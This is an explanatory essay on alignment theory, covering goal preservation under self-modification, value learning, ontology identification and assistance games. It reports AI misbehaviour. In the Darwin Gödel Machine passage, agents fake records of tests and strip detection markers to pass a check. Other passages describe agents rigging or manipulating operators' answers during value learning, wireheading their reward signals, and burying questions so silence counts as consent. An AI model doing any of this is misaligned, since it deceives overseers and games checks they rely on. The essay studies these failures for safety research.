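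Suppose the agent would win 60% of its games if it kept trying and 5% if it stopped caring, and a win is worth 1. Its choice depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. It expects 1 from the command and 0.6 from playing on, so it types the command.
- An ignorant agent assumes that it will go on playing as before, whatever happens to its code. It expects 0.6 either way, so it has no reason to avoid the command.
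- A realistic agent predicts that the command would make it stop trying, and scores the result with its present utility function. It expects 0.05 from the command and 0.6 from playing on, so it plays on.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for realistic agents. They think designers who forget about self-modification are likely to build one of the other two kinds. Designers don't have to penalize self-modification in the utility function, and doing so could prevent useful changes, such as a faster way of calculating the same answers.

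Everitt and colleagues also distinguish self-modification from ordinary learning. An agent that plays better after a thousand games may still be following the same policy, because a policy specifies what to do after every possible history. This distinction partly answers the commenter's objection that nearly all learning is self-modification.

The result applies to agents that maximise expected utility perfectly. A trained language model has no written utility function, so its developers can't simply inspect one to tell which kind of agent the model resembles. A realistic agent would also protect a bad goal as carefully as a good one.

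### Testing each change

The alternative is to make a change and see whether it helps. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to programs such as EURISKO, which rewrote its own problem-solving rules in the early 1980s but needed its user to remove the bad ones. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and others developed an algorithm that undid changes to a system's policy if they did not speed up its long-term rewards.

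The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this approach to programs that write code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how the underlying language model was trained. Their system therefore replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with test scores. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some code that gives it tools, and repeats these steps:

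1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores make an agent more likely to be picked and having many offspring makes it less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

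The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, because one of them may lead to a better agent several generations later. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions without the archive, or in which the original agent made all the changes, did worse.

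These gains are evidence that a system can improve its own tools without proofs, but they are little evidence about whether a successor's goals can be trusted. The language model never changed, so parents and offspring differed only in the code around it. The tests measured programming ability, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues assumed would also make an agent better at modifying itself. The method for choosing parents was also fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

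The system also cheated on one of its checks. Sakana AI, a company involved in the research, reported that some agents had faked records of software tests they never ran. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored it with a program that looked for certain markers in the records. In some cases the system removed the markers, which gave it a good score without solving the problem.

### Limits on automatic approval

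Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether any automatic check could approve exactly the changes that are improvements. They call the check a gate and require it always to reach a decision. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a particular input, and otherwise scores 0. The current program scores 0. Someone then writes a replacement that runs the gate on itself:

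- If the gate accepts the replacement, it outputs 0. The gate has approved a change that isn't an improvement.
- If the gate rejects the replacement, it outputs 1. The gate has blocked a real improvement.

So every gate the theorem covers fails on some replacement. Making the gate's decisions partly random doesn't prevent this, and keeping its code secret only makes the bad replacement harder to find. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not the kind of computer program the theorem covers.

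Moser and colleagues say that their proof uses classical tools and that the result is close to Rice's theorem, which establishes that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what other programs compute. The result rules out having two guarantees together, but a gate can still have the one that matters more for safety, the guarantee against approving bad changes. The Gödel machine has this guarantee if its axioms are sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

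Both guarantees become possible if the gate considers a limited number of replacements and gives each a limited time to run. But they then apply only to the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which each change raises this score and lowers the true one. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Program | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
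|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second change | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third change | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change makes one slow answer fast and another wrong. All three pass the gate, although the final program solves only half the tasks the original could. This danger is more ordinary than the replacement that runs the gate on itself, because nobody here is trying to fool the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss in this example.

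### Rules inside the program

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, conclude that a safety rule for a self-modifying program can be guaranteed only by something the program can't rewrite, such as separate hardware or an institution that can veto changes. They study programs that contain a full description of themselves, simulate their own behaviour for a limited time, evaluate it and produce a modified version. They prove that some finite series of modifications can turn any such program into any other program, so every part of the code can change, including a safety rule and the part that enforces it.

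The theorem is about what modifications are possible. Its proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything, so it doesn't show that a program with a more selective evaluator would ever remove the rule. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent can also make any modification, but it keeps its goal because it prefers to. A designer who could be sure of building such an agent would have less need for an outside barrier.

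Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also propose that sustained self-improvement requires a system to model its own workings well enough to predict the effects of changing them. They prove a version of this for their formal programs, provided the program works out its own changes and gets no outside copy of its code. For language models it remains a conjecture. They think current models have only fragments of this ability, based on a review of other people's experiments, which partly disagree.

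### What tests can show about a successor's goals

AI companies already have to make these judgements, because they use their own models to help develop new ones.

Tests can show that a successor has a particular fault, and they can put an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail in situations like those tested. A successor that fails 1 time in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests, so one that passes them all probably fails less often than that. But it could still fail hundreds of times in a million decisions, and the estimate doesn't apply to situations unlike the tests.

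Inferring a goal from test results is harder, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour. One program that controls a dam might have the goal of preventing overflow, and another the goal of keeping the water gauge's reading low. The two act alike in every test with a working gauge. A test with a broken gauge would distinguish them, but the designers would have to think of running it.

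Designers could also test whether a successor protects its goal by giving it a bug like the one in the chess interface. If the successor types the command, they know that it doesn't protect its goal. If it keeps playing, it may care about winning, or it may have recognised the test.

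## Learning a utility function instead of writing one

An agent that protects its goal is only useful if the goal is a good one. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) argues that people probably cannot write such a goal directly. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and having an intelligent system produce as much recognised happiness as it could. The system would do best by building huge numbers of mechanical puppets that the program recognises as happy. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

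Designers could patch the goal by requiring real people. The system might then drug them, and if the designers banned drugs, it might stimulate their brains' pleasure centres directly. Each patch blocks one route, but the system still searches for the highest count. Soares quotes Stuart Russell's explanation that a system will often push whatever its goal leaves out to extreme values. Hibbard's goal leaves out the size of the happy figures and whether they matter morally, so the system makes them small and mindless.

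With a reward signal, people can judge results as they see them instead of writing down everything they want in advance. But as with AIXI, a capable agent might seize control of the signal. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* calls this "wireheading" and prefers a utility function defined over states of the world.

### Averaging over possible utility functions

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that is unsure which utility function is right, which he called a value learner. Its designers supply a set of possible utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. In simplified notation, the agent chooses its action like this:

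$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes. The sum on the right scores a history with every utility function U, weighted by how probable U would be after that history. The other sum averages these scores over the histories that might follow action a. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that can take a sandwich to someone's home or workplace. If the drone will find out on the way which place the person prefers, it should score each delivery using what it will know by the time it delivers.

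Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.7 to utility function U1 and 0.3 to U2. Option A is worth 10 under U1 and −50 under U2, while option B is worth 4 under both. The agent can ask its operator which function is right, but asking reduces utility by 1.

- Choose A: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8
- Choose B: 4
- Ask first: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 7.2

So the agent asks, then takes A if the answer is U1 and B if it is U2. An agent certain of its utility function would have no reason to ask.

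Now suppose the agent can force the operator to answer "U1", with the same 1-point penalty as asking honestly. If its evidence rule accepts any answer, the agent will then be certain of U1 and take A, so it scores this plan at 10 − 1 = 9 and prefers it to asking honestly. But under the agent's present beliefs, the plan is worth −8 − 1 = −9.

A better evidence rule would ignore forced answers. After forcing one, the agent would still be unsure, take B, and end up with 4 − 1 = 3. It would therefore do better to ask honestly. Dewey's formula works with either rule, so the designers have to find one that the agent can't exploit.

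### Agents that influence what they learn

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, notes that an agent could rig an answer without force by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, or asking leading questions. His main example is an agent that is 50% sure it should bake cakes and 50% sure it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts for 1 under the matching utility function.

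If the agent asks which is right, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it scores as 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it prefers to ask. A small mistake in the formula, having the agent judge its later actions by its present 50–50 values, reverses this preference. The two possible results of asking are then worth only 0.5 and 1.5, for an average of 1. This is less than the 1.5 it expects from not asking, so it prefers not to learn.

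Even with the correct formula, the agent may avoid asking a question when it knows the answer. Suppose it has predicted that the operator will say "cake". Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, but if it doesn't ask, its values stay at 50–50 and the three deaths still score 1.5.

Armstrong therefore requires that no action change the probability that the agent expects to give any utility function later:

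$$E\big[P(u \text{ is correct} \mid a)\big] = P(u \text{ is correct})$$

An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must already believe "cake", but this requirement isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of whichever thing is easy or one of whichever is hard, and will find out which is which before it acts. Without the informant, it expects to score 1.5. If the informant were going to say that the hard option is the right one, the agent would expect only 1, so it would avoid the informant. The requirement doesn't rule this out, because the probabilities of cake and death would be 0.5 either way. Armstrong fixes this by applying the requirement given any further fact, such as "cakes are easy". He did not know how to build an agent that satisfies this stronger requirement and thought it might be too strict.

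He also describes a cruder design, in which the agent changes its utility function on command and gets compensation for the change. If it expects a utility of 10 under the old function and 4 under the new one, it gets an extra 6, so it has no reason to resist or encourage the command. But it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that pursue a goal while still learning what it is. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. A banker gets a reward of 10 and a doctor gets 1. They distinguish three cases:

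- Uninfluenceable: the right reward function depends only on facts outside the child's control. For example, the parents always agree, so asking either one simply reveals the answer.
- Unriggable: no choice changes the reward function that the child expects on average. For example, each parent independently has a 50% chance of saying "banker".
- Riggable: the child's choice can change that average. For example, the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child picks a career by picking a parent.

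In the riggable case, the child will ask the mother even if asking lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. The child accepts a guaranteed loss of reward to get an easier goal.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. The agent makes this change because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The process still counts as unriggable because the chance that the reward will be for a White win is still 50%.

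Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid, where an agent could visit either parent or go straight to some money or a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent visited neither and took the money. It scored itself 4.9 because it still counted "banker" as 50% likely, but its score under the doctor's reward function was −0.1.

Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. For example, designers could tell the agent to maximise the reward function that people would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched it on. The agent could still write its own message, but doing so would give it no information about what the people would have written. In the grid experiments, these agents' goal was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. When the agents already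 knew her answer, they went directly to the right object. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, they learned to ask her, although the father was closer. A learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and a "parent" in the agent's world-model.

### Finding diamonds in a new model

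Soares considers teaching values with labelled examples, much as people train a program to recognise cats. The system builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the outcomes of its actions. People label outcomes as good or bad, and the system adjusts its ratings of outcomes to match the labels. A cat recogniser always gets pictures in the same format, but an outcome is a description in the system's world-model, and the format of those descriptions may change as the system learns.

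Suppose programmers want an AI system to make diamonds, so they score outcomes by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They write a tool that finds these atoms in the system's first world-model. The system then develops a better model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and gives it a probability of 99.99%. The tool finds no carbon atoms in the new model, so every action scores 0 there. The system's choices now depend entirely on the 0.01% chance that carbon atoms are fundamental. The system should have recognised that a nucleus with six protons belongs to a carbon atom.

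De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to automate the translation of an agent's values from an old model of the world to a new one. His method matches each state in the new model with one or more states in the old one. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states that match it. His test case is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four squares until it discovers that there are five.

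A good translation should let either model do the other's work. To predict the effect of a step in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its position into the old model, take the step there and translate the result back. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should agree about what the agent will see. A search program looked for the translation with the smallest errors. The best of ten attempts gave this result, numbering the squares from the left:

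| New square | Matching old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Old square 4 was the goal, so new square 5 gets a value of 1 and the others get 0. The agent walks to the right-hand end, as people would expect. If the goal had been old square 3, new square 4 would have gotten a value of 1 and new square 3 about 0.5.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only on models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones. The corridor is also an easy case, because the agent can see when it is at either end, which helps match the squares. A system that makes diamonds may have no sensor that identifies them so directly.

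Soares suggests that a system could reidentify what its labels refer to whenever its model improves. He thinks this would require a better understanding of multi-level models, since people rarely think of everyday objects as collections of atoms.

A later version of the problem involves a diamond in a vault. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people train a "reporter" to answer questions using the AI's internal model. The reporter might translate what the AI knows, or it might say whatever people would believe after watching the video. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers until a thief takes the diamond and fakes the video. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* points out that an honest translator may have to be complicated if it translates from a very large model, so choosing the simpler reporter might not select the honest one.

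Others doubt that any automatic method could work in every case. Suppose a robotic surgeon could turn a pet dog into its mirror image. People's answers about ordinary dogs may not settle whether this harms the dog, so a method that always got such cases right would seem to need information about human values that its training data lacks. One reply is that assuming a true boundary between the categories exists provides this information, but that assumption doesn't specify where the boundary is.

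Armstrong has continued to work on extending concepts to unfamiliar situations, which he considers central to AI alignment. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he says that a car painted a new colour is obviously still a car, but that after an extreme change of world-model it may be unclear what to do. So the general problem was still open in 2022.

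Ontology identification is still relevant to current proposals. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes aligning autonomous systems with human values either by building systems that can reason morally or by giving them a broad set of values and rules for ranking those values. It argues that the first approach is unrealistic and that such systems might not share human values anyway. Both approaches depend on ontology identification. For instance, a rule against deception is useful only if the system can tell which events in its world-model are deceptions.

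### What the examples leave open

Even if the system finds the right objects in its model, the labels may fit more than one goal. Suppose people label real cases of human happiness with high ratings and real cases of suffering with low ones. The system might learn to value human-shaped things that claim to be happy, and build puppets. Nobody had given happy-looking puppets a low rating, because the case seemed too obvious to include.

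Soares wants the system to notice when its training examples are ambiguous and ask about the ambiguity. Taylor and colleagues put this problem, which they call inductive ambiguity identification, first on their 2016 list. A system that asks about everything isn't much help, because its programmers might lose interest while it asks about wind patterns and elevation, before it asks whether brains matter.

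Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples. Suppose a child hears the word "horse" applied to three animals, all of them horses. The word might mean "horse", "animal" or "horse, but not a Clydesdale". If one animal in ten is a horse, three random animals would all be horses only one time in 1,000, so "animal" is unlikely. "Horse, but not a Clydesdale" fits the examples but is a strange category to have its own word, so "horse" is the most likely meaning.

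This reasoning may not rule out the puppets. Nearly all the happy-looking human figures in the world today are real people, so random examples would look much the same whether the category was "happy people" or "happy-looking figures". The difference matters only once the system can build puppets in large numbers.

A system with a good model of its operators might infer that they care more about brains than about the wind. Soares describes a "do what I mean" design, in which the system marks part of its world-model as the operator, extracts the operator's preferences from it and rates outcomes by those preferences. Inferring preferences from behaviour is one way to begin.

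Satisfying the operator's preferences about what they observe isn't enough. Suppose the operator has a friend who needs to go into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that the friend is safe, and use the resources it saved to improve the operator's life. An operator who trusts the system may prefer what they observe in the second case, but most people who knew the facts would not prefer that outcome.

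The system might also manipulate the operator into having preferences that are easier to satisfy. Designers can't prevent this by forbidding all influence on the operator, because every question the system asks has some effect.

### What people would want on reflection

An operator may not know what they want, or may want something they would later regret. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as the goal for an AI, is meant to deal with both cases. CEV is what people would want if they knew more, thought longer, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together.

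He gives the example of Fred, who wants to kill Steve. Fred says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people. Without the hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve isn't part of his extrapolated volition.

Yudkowsky uses three measures to decide how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is.
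- Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict each other.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

The system would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, an early system would call a programmer or shut itself down.

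Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point. It would first determine what system humanity wanted, and it could then replace itself with that system. He preferred this to a fixed list of moral principles because the programmers might choose the wrong ones. He also warned that the problems he was still working on might be "impossible or ill-defined".

The programmers would still have to choose the first method of extrapolation, and different methods might lead to different results. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* adds that people's moral views depend heavily on their social surroundings, and that some people may want to protect their views from further reflection. The system would have to either override those people's current wish or keep whatever views their surroundings happened to give them.

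People's wishes may also be impossible to combine. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* draws on results in ethics that appear to rule out any fully satisfactory formal definition of what is good for a population. Such conflicts can arise even when three people vote on three plans. One person ranks the plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so majority voting gives no best plan. Yudkowsky didn't propose a majority vote, and his system could decline to act where wishes conflict. But if they conflict on most important questions, the system would do very little.

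The extrapolation could also go wrong. Soares considers a system that looks for moral arguments that would change its operators' minds. A powerful search might find arguments that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions. Asking the operators which arguments are valid might not help, because an invalid argument could still persuade them. If the system simulated its operators in enough detail to predict their conclusions, the simulations might be conscious.

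In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to turn this idea into a precise goal. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains, the designers make a mathematical model of one person's brain and specify an environment where that person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever function the person ends up producing. Like "the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$", it is easy to define but extremely hard to calculate. The hope is that the AI could at least estimate it.

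Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the AI control problem. The goal relies on one person's judgement, and centuries alone might change that person in ways they would not want. Yudkowsky had warned against extrapolating who someone would become if they made their decisions alone in a padded cell.

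The AI might also be able to influence its own goal. If the person in the model predicts how the AI will behave, the AI's decision affects what the person writes, much as an agent's decision affects the prediction in Newcomb's problem. The AI would then have a reason to behave in whatever way led the person to write an easy goal. This could not happen if the person never considered the AI's behaviour, but someone who has centuries to think and whose task is to write the AI's goal may find it hard not to consider it.

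## Inferring what people value from what they do and say

A system that learns people's values gets most of its evidence from their behaviour, including the drinks, homes and careers they choose and what they say and write about what they want. To infer a utility function from this evidence, the system needs assumptions about how well people's choices serve their wishes.

### Working backwards from behaviour

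In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function and a program learns behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein called this approach a good start, and also asked how to extract someone's preferences from an increasingly accurate model that eventually describes the person as one more part of the physical world.

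The algorithms that Ng and Russell published in 2000 assume that the person acts optimally. Suppose the person follows a fixed policy π. A reward function R, which gives each state of the world a number, explains this policy if the following holds for every alternative action a:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

$P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another when the person follows their usual policy, and $P_a$ contains the probabilities when they take action $a$ instead. The number $\gamma$ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The expression $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the total reward the person can expect from each state onwards. So the condition means that the person could never gain by deviating once and then returning to their usual policy.

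A reward of 0 everywhere always satisfies this condition, because no other behaviour would earn more. To choose among the many rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred those under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the zero reward, but the behaviour does not show that people's real wishes have this property.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves the person's order of preference unchanged. More observation can remove some of the rest. For example, someone who takes the bus every rainy day may like buses or may dislike getting wet, and a system can find out by watching what they do on a dry day. People's mistakes also cause ambiguity, which more observation may not remove.

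### People who make mistakes

The usual way to allow for mistakes is to assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. If the gap in value between tea and coffee is g, and β measures how carefully the person chooses, then:

$$P(\text{tea}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta g}}$$

At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, they pick the better drink more and more often, until they pick it almost every time. Suppose someone picks tea 88% of the time.

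- With a gap of 2 and ordinary care (β = 1), the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88.
- With a gap of 1 and twice the care (β = 2), it also gives 0.88.

Watching another thousand cups won't separate β from g, because the formula depends only on their product. But the size of g can still affect what the system should do. If the system knows that a trip to the shop leaves this person worse off by 1.5, it should fetch tea if g is 2 and stay at home if g is 1.

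Other choices help if the system assumes the person takes the same care over all of them. Suppose the person picks tea over juice 73% of the time, which means that β times the gap in value between tea and juice is 1. The gap between tea and coffee must then be twice as large, whatever β is. But people don't take the same care over everything. Someone may choose drinks absent-mindedly and a mortgage carefully.

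People's mistakes follow patterns. In one experiment, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as wine. A system that models errors as purely random might infer that people with high last digits value wine more. Researchers have built systems that infer preferences and particular biases together, such as giving too much weight to the near future, but someone has to specify which biases to look for.

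The formula also works with negative numbers. If g is −2 and β is −1, the person prefers coffee but tends to pick the drink they like less, so the probability of tea is again 0.88.

### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this last possibility in general. They describe a person with two parts. One is a reward function R, and the other is a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. The system sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Three very different people could all pick tea every time:

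| Planner | Reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Tea |
| Ignores rewards and always picks tea | Tea 0, coffee 0 | Tea |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would not help. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour if the planner is chosen to match. Combining this with an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, they show that whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward function under which it incurs at least half the maximum possible loss.

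Results of this kind usually disappear once a learner prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward together, and show that this does not help:

1. Take the simplest pair that produces the person's behaviour. Running its planner on its reward gives the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy.
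2. Another short addition turns the policy into the pair "ignore rewards and follow this policy" and "every reward is 0".
3. This empty pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair of all.
4. Now take the correct pair. Reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it starts. The behaviour stays the same, and the description grows by very little.

A system that relied on the empty pair would have no reason to help with anything, and one that relied on the reversed pair would work against everything the person wants.

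The argument also depends on the correct pair being more complicated than the empty one, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture. A correct pair would have to specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence people more when they buy chocolate than wine. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about this between and within cultures, and even with their own earlier answers.

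Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is written as the single character "0", and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. In a 2019 reply, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a similar argument would apply to physics, where scientists also split what they observe into two parts, the laws of nature and the starting conditions. If simplicity works in physics, the argument must be flawed.

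The theorem also covers only inference from behaviour. A brain scan might show that a person compares options before choosing, which would count against the planner that ignores rewards. But someone would still have to decide which brain signals represent what the person wants and which represent habit or craving.

Asking people directly does not avoid the problem, since speech is behaviour too. A system that takes "I prefer tea" as evidence that the speaker prefers tea has assumed that people usually mean what they say, which is sensible but does not come from the data. People work out each other's wishes every day and often reach the same conclusions, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough. Their result rules out a learner with no assumptions about people, but it does not show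 that good assumptions are hard to supply.

### Games with a shared reward

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is unaware of being watched. It also doesn't specify what the machine should do with the reward function it infers. A robot that learns that its owner wants coffee should bring the owner coffee rather than start wanting coffee for itself.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) dealt with both points by describing the situation as a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a machine both act and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the person knows. The machine starts with probabilities for θ, as Dewey's value learner does for utility functions, and updates them as the person acts.

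Because the reward is shared, the person has a reason to teach the machine. In an example from the paper, a person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The machine initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the true value is 0.49.

- If the person considers only their own two items, two staples are best, at 1.02. The machine infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5, takes 0.25 as its average, and makes 90 staples. The total is 92 × 0.51 = 46.92.
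- If the person makes one of each, they get only 1.00 for their own items. But a machine that recognises this as a signal makes 50 of each, and the total is 51.

The best demonstration therefore differs from what would be best for someone working alone. A machine that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would wrongly infer from it that the person values both items exactly equally. The gain also depends on the person and the machine interpreting the demonstration the same way, which is a lot to expect of someone who has never studied the game.

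For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in small examples, because the machine has to plan while considering every goal the person might have. In *AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger one, in which an assistant helps a user build a house in Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

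The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network predicts the user's next actions and the reward for each change to the building, and the assistant uses these predictions to search possible plans. In simulation, this assistant did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning without search. In a study with human participants, it significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed to finish a house.

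The experiment shows that a machine can help while uncertain about an enormous number of goals, but all of these goals are arrangements of blocks. MIRI's main objection to assistance games concerns a machine whose list of possible goals leaves out the right one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The AI would ask about colours and update on the answers, but no answer could lead it to stop making paperclips. Designers therefore still have to provide a set of possible goals that includes something close to what people want.

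### Learning everything or learning enough

How closely the learned goal must match what people value depends on what the machine will do with it. In a series of posts on value learning that began in 2018, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, used Christiano's earlier distinction between ambitious and narrow value learning. Ambitious value learning aims for a utility function good enough for a superintelligent system to maximise without further supervision. Narrow value learning aims to learn only what a system needs for its present work. For example, a travel assistant should learn that its user dislikes early flights, but it doesn't need to know what the user would want for humanity in a thousand years.

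Ambiguity about mistakes is most serious for the ambitious version. In one post in the series, Christiano considers a system with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of how someone would act in any situation. The system could imitate the person perfectly, but to do better than the person, it would have to identify which of their actions were mistakes. The most accurate model of the person reproduces the mistakes along with everything else. If a chess player keeps losing their queen to the same trap, for example, a model that assumes they enjoy losing it could predict their moves as well as one that assumes they are making a mistake.

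Christiano also argues that a roughly right idea of what people want may be enough for a system that works under their direction. Suppose an assistant assigns a 60% chance to its user wanting to sell a house and a 40% chance to the user wanting to keep it. In either case, the user would object if the assistant sold the house without asking. Most people want their assistants to keep them informed, avoid deceiving them and leave important decisions to them. A system can learn these wishes without settling any deep question about values, and following them leads it to ask when it is unsure what else the user wants.

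This argument works best for a system that considers a modest number of ordinary plans. A more powerful search may find plans that satisfy the rough idea but not the wish behind it. For example, the assistant could bury its question about the house in a long message and take the user's silence as consent. Christiano answers that a system with a reasonable understanding of people would know that they would object to this too. The disagreement is about whether errors in the system's understanding stay small and correctable, or the search for good plans selects plans that exploit them.

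### The dispute over language models

Since 2023, this disagreement has centred on language models, which learn from human writing and can answer moral questions sensibly. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should conclude that alignment is easier than they had thought. He separated three achievements:

- An AI understands human values.
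- People have an explicit function, which they can consult, that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person.
- An AI tries to bring about the outcomes that this function favours.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected understanding values to be the hard part, and that the third problem was unsolved. His claim was about the second problem. An AI that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent, but people could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. He thought GPT-4 was close to providing a function that MIRI had expected to be hard to obtain.

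Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, replied under Barnett's post. Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values mattered because designers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, which is harder than putting in a simple goal. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of the machine if anyone could build it, but they don't solve the main problem.

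Yudkowsky's reply is mostly about the first and third achievements, as Barnett complained. Soares eventually addressed the second. He said the hard part of specifying values is finding a concept that stays good when a powerful system optimises for it, and that a system's ability to answer moral questions as well as a person does not provide such a concept.

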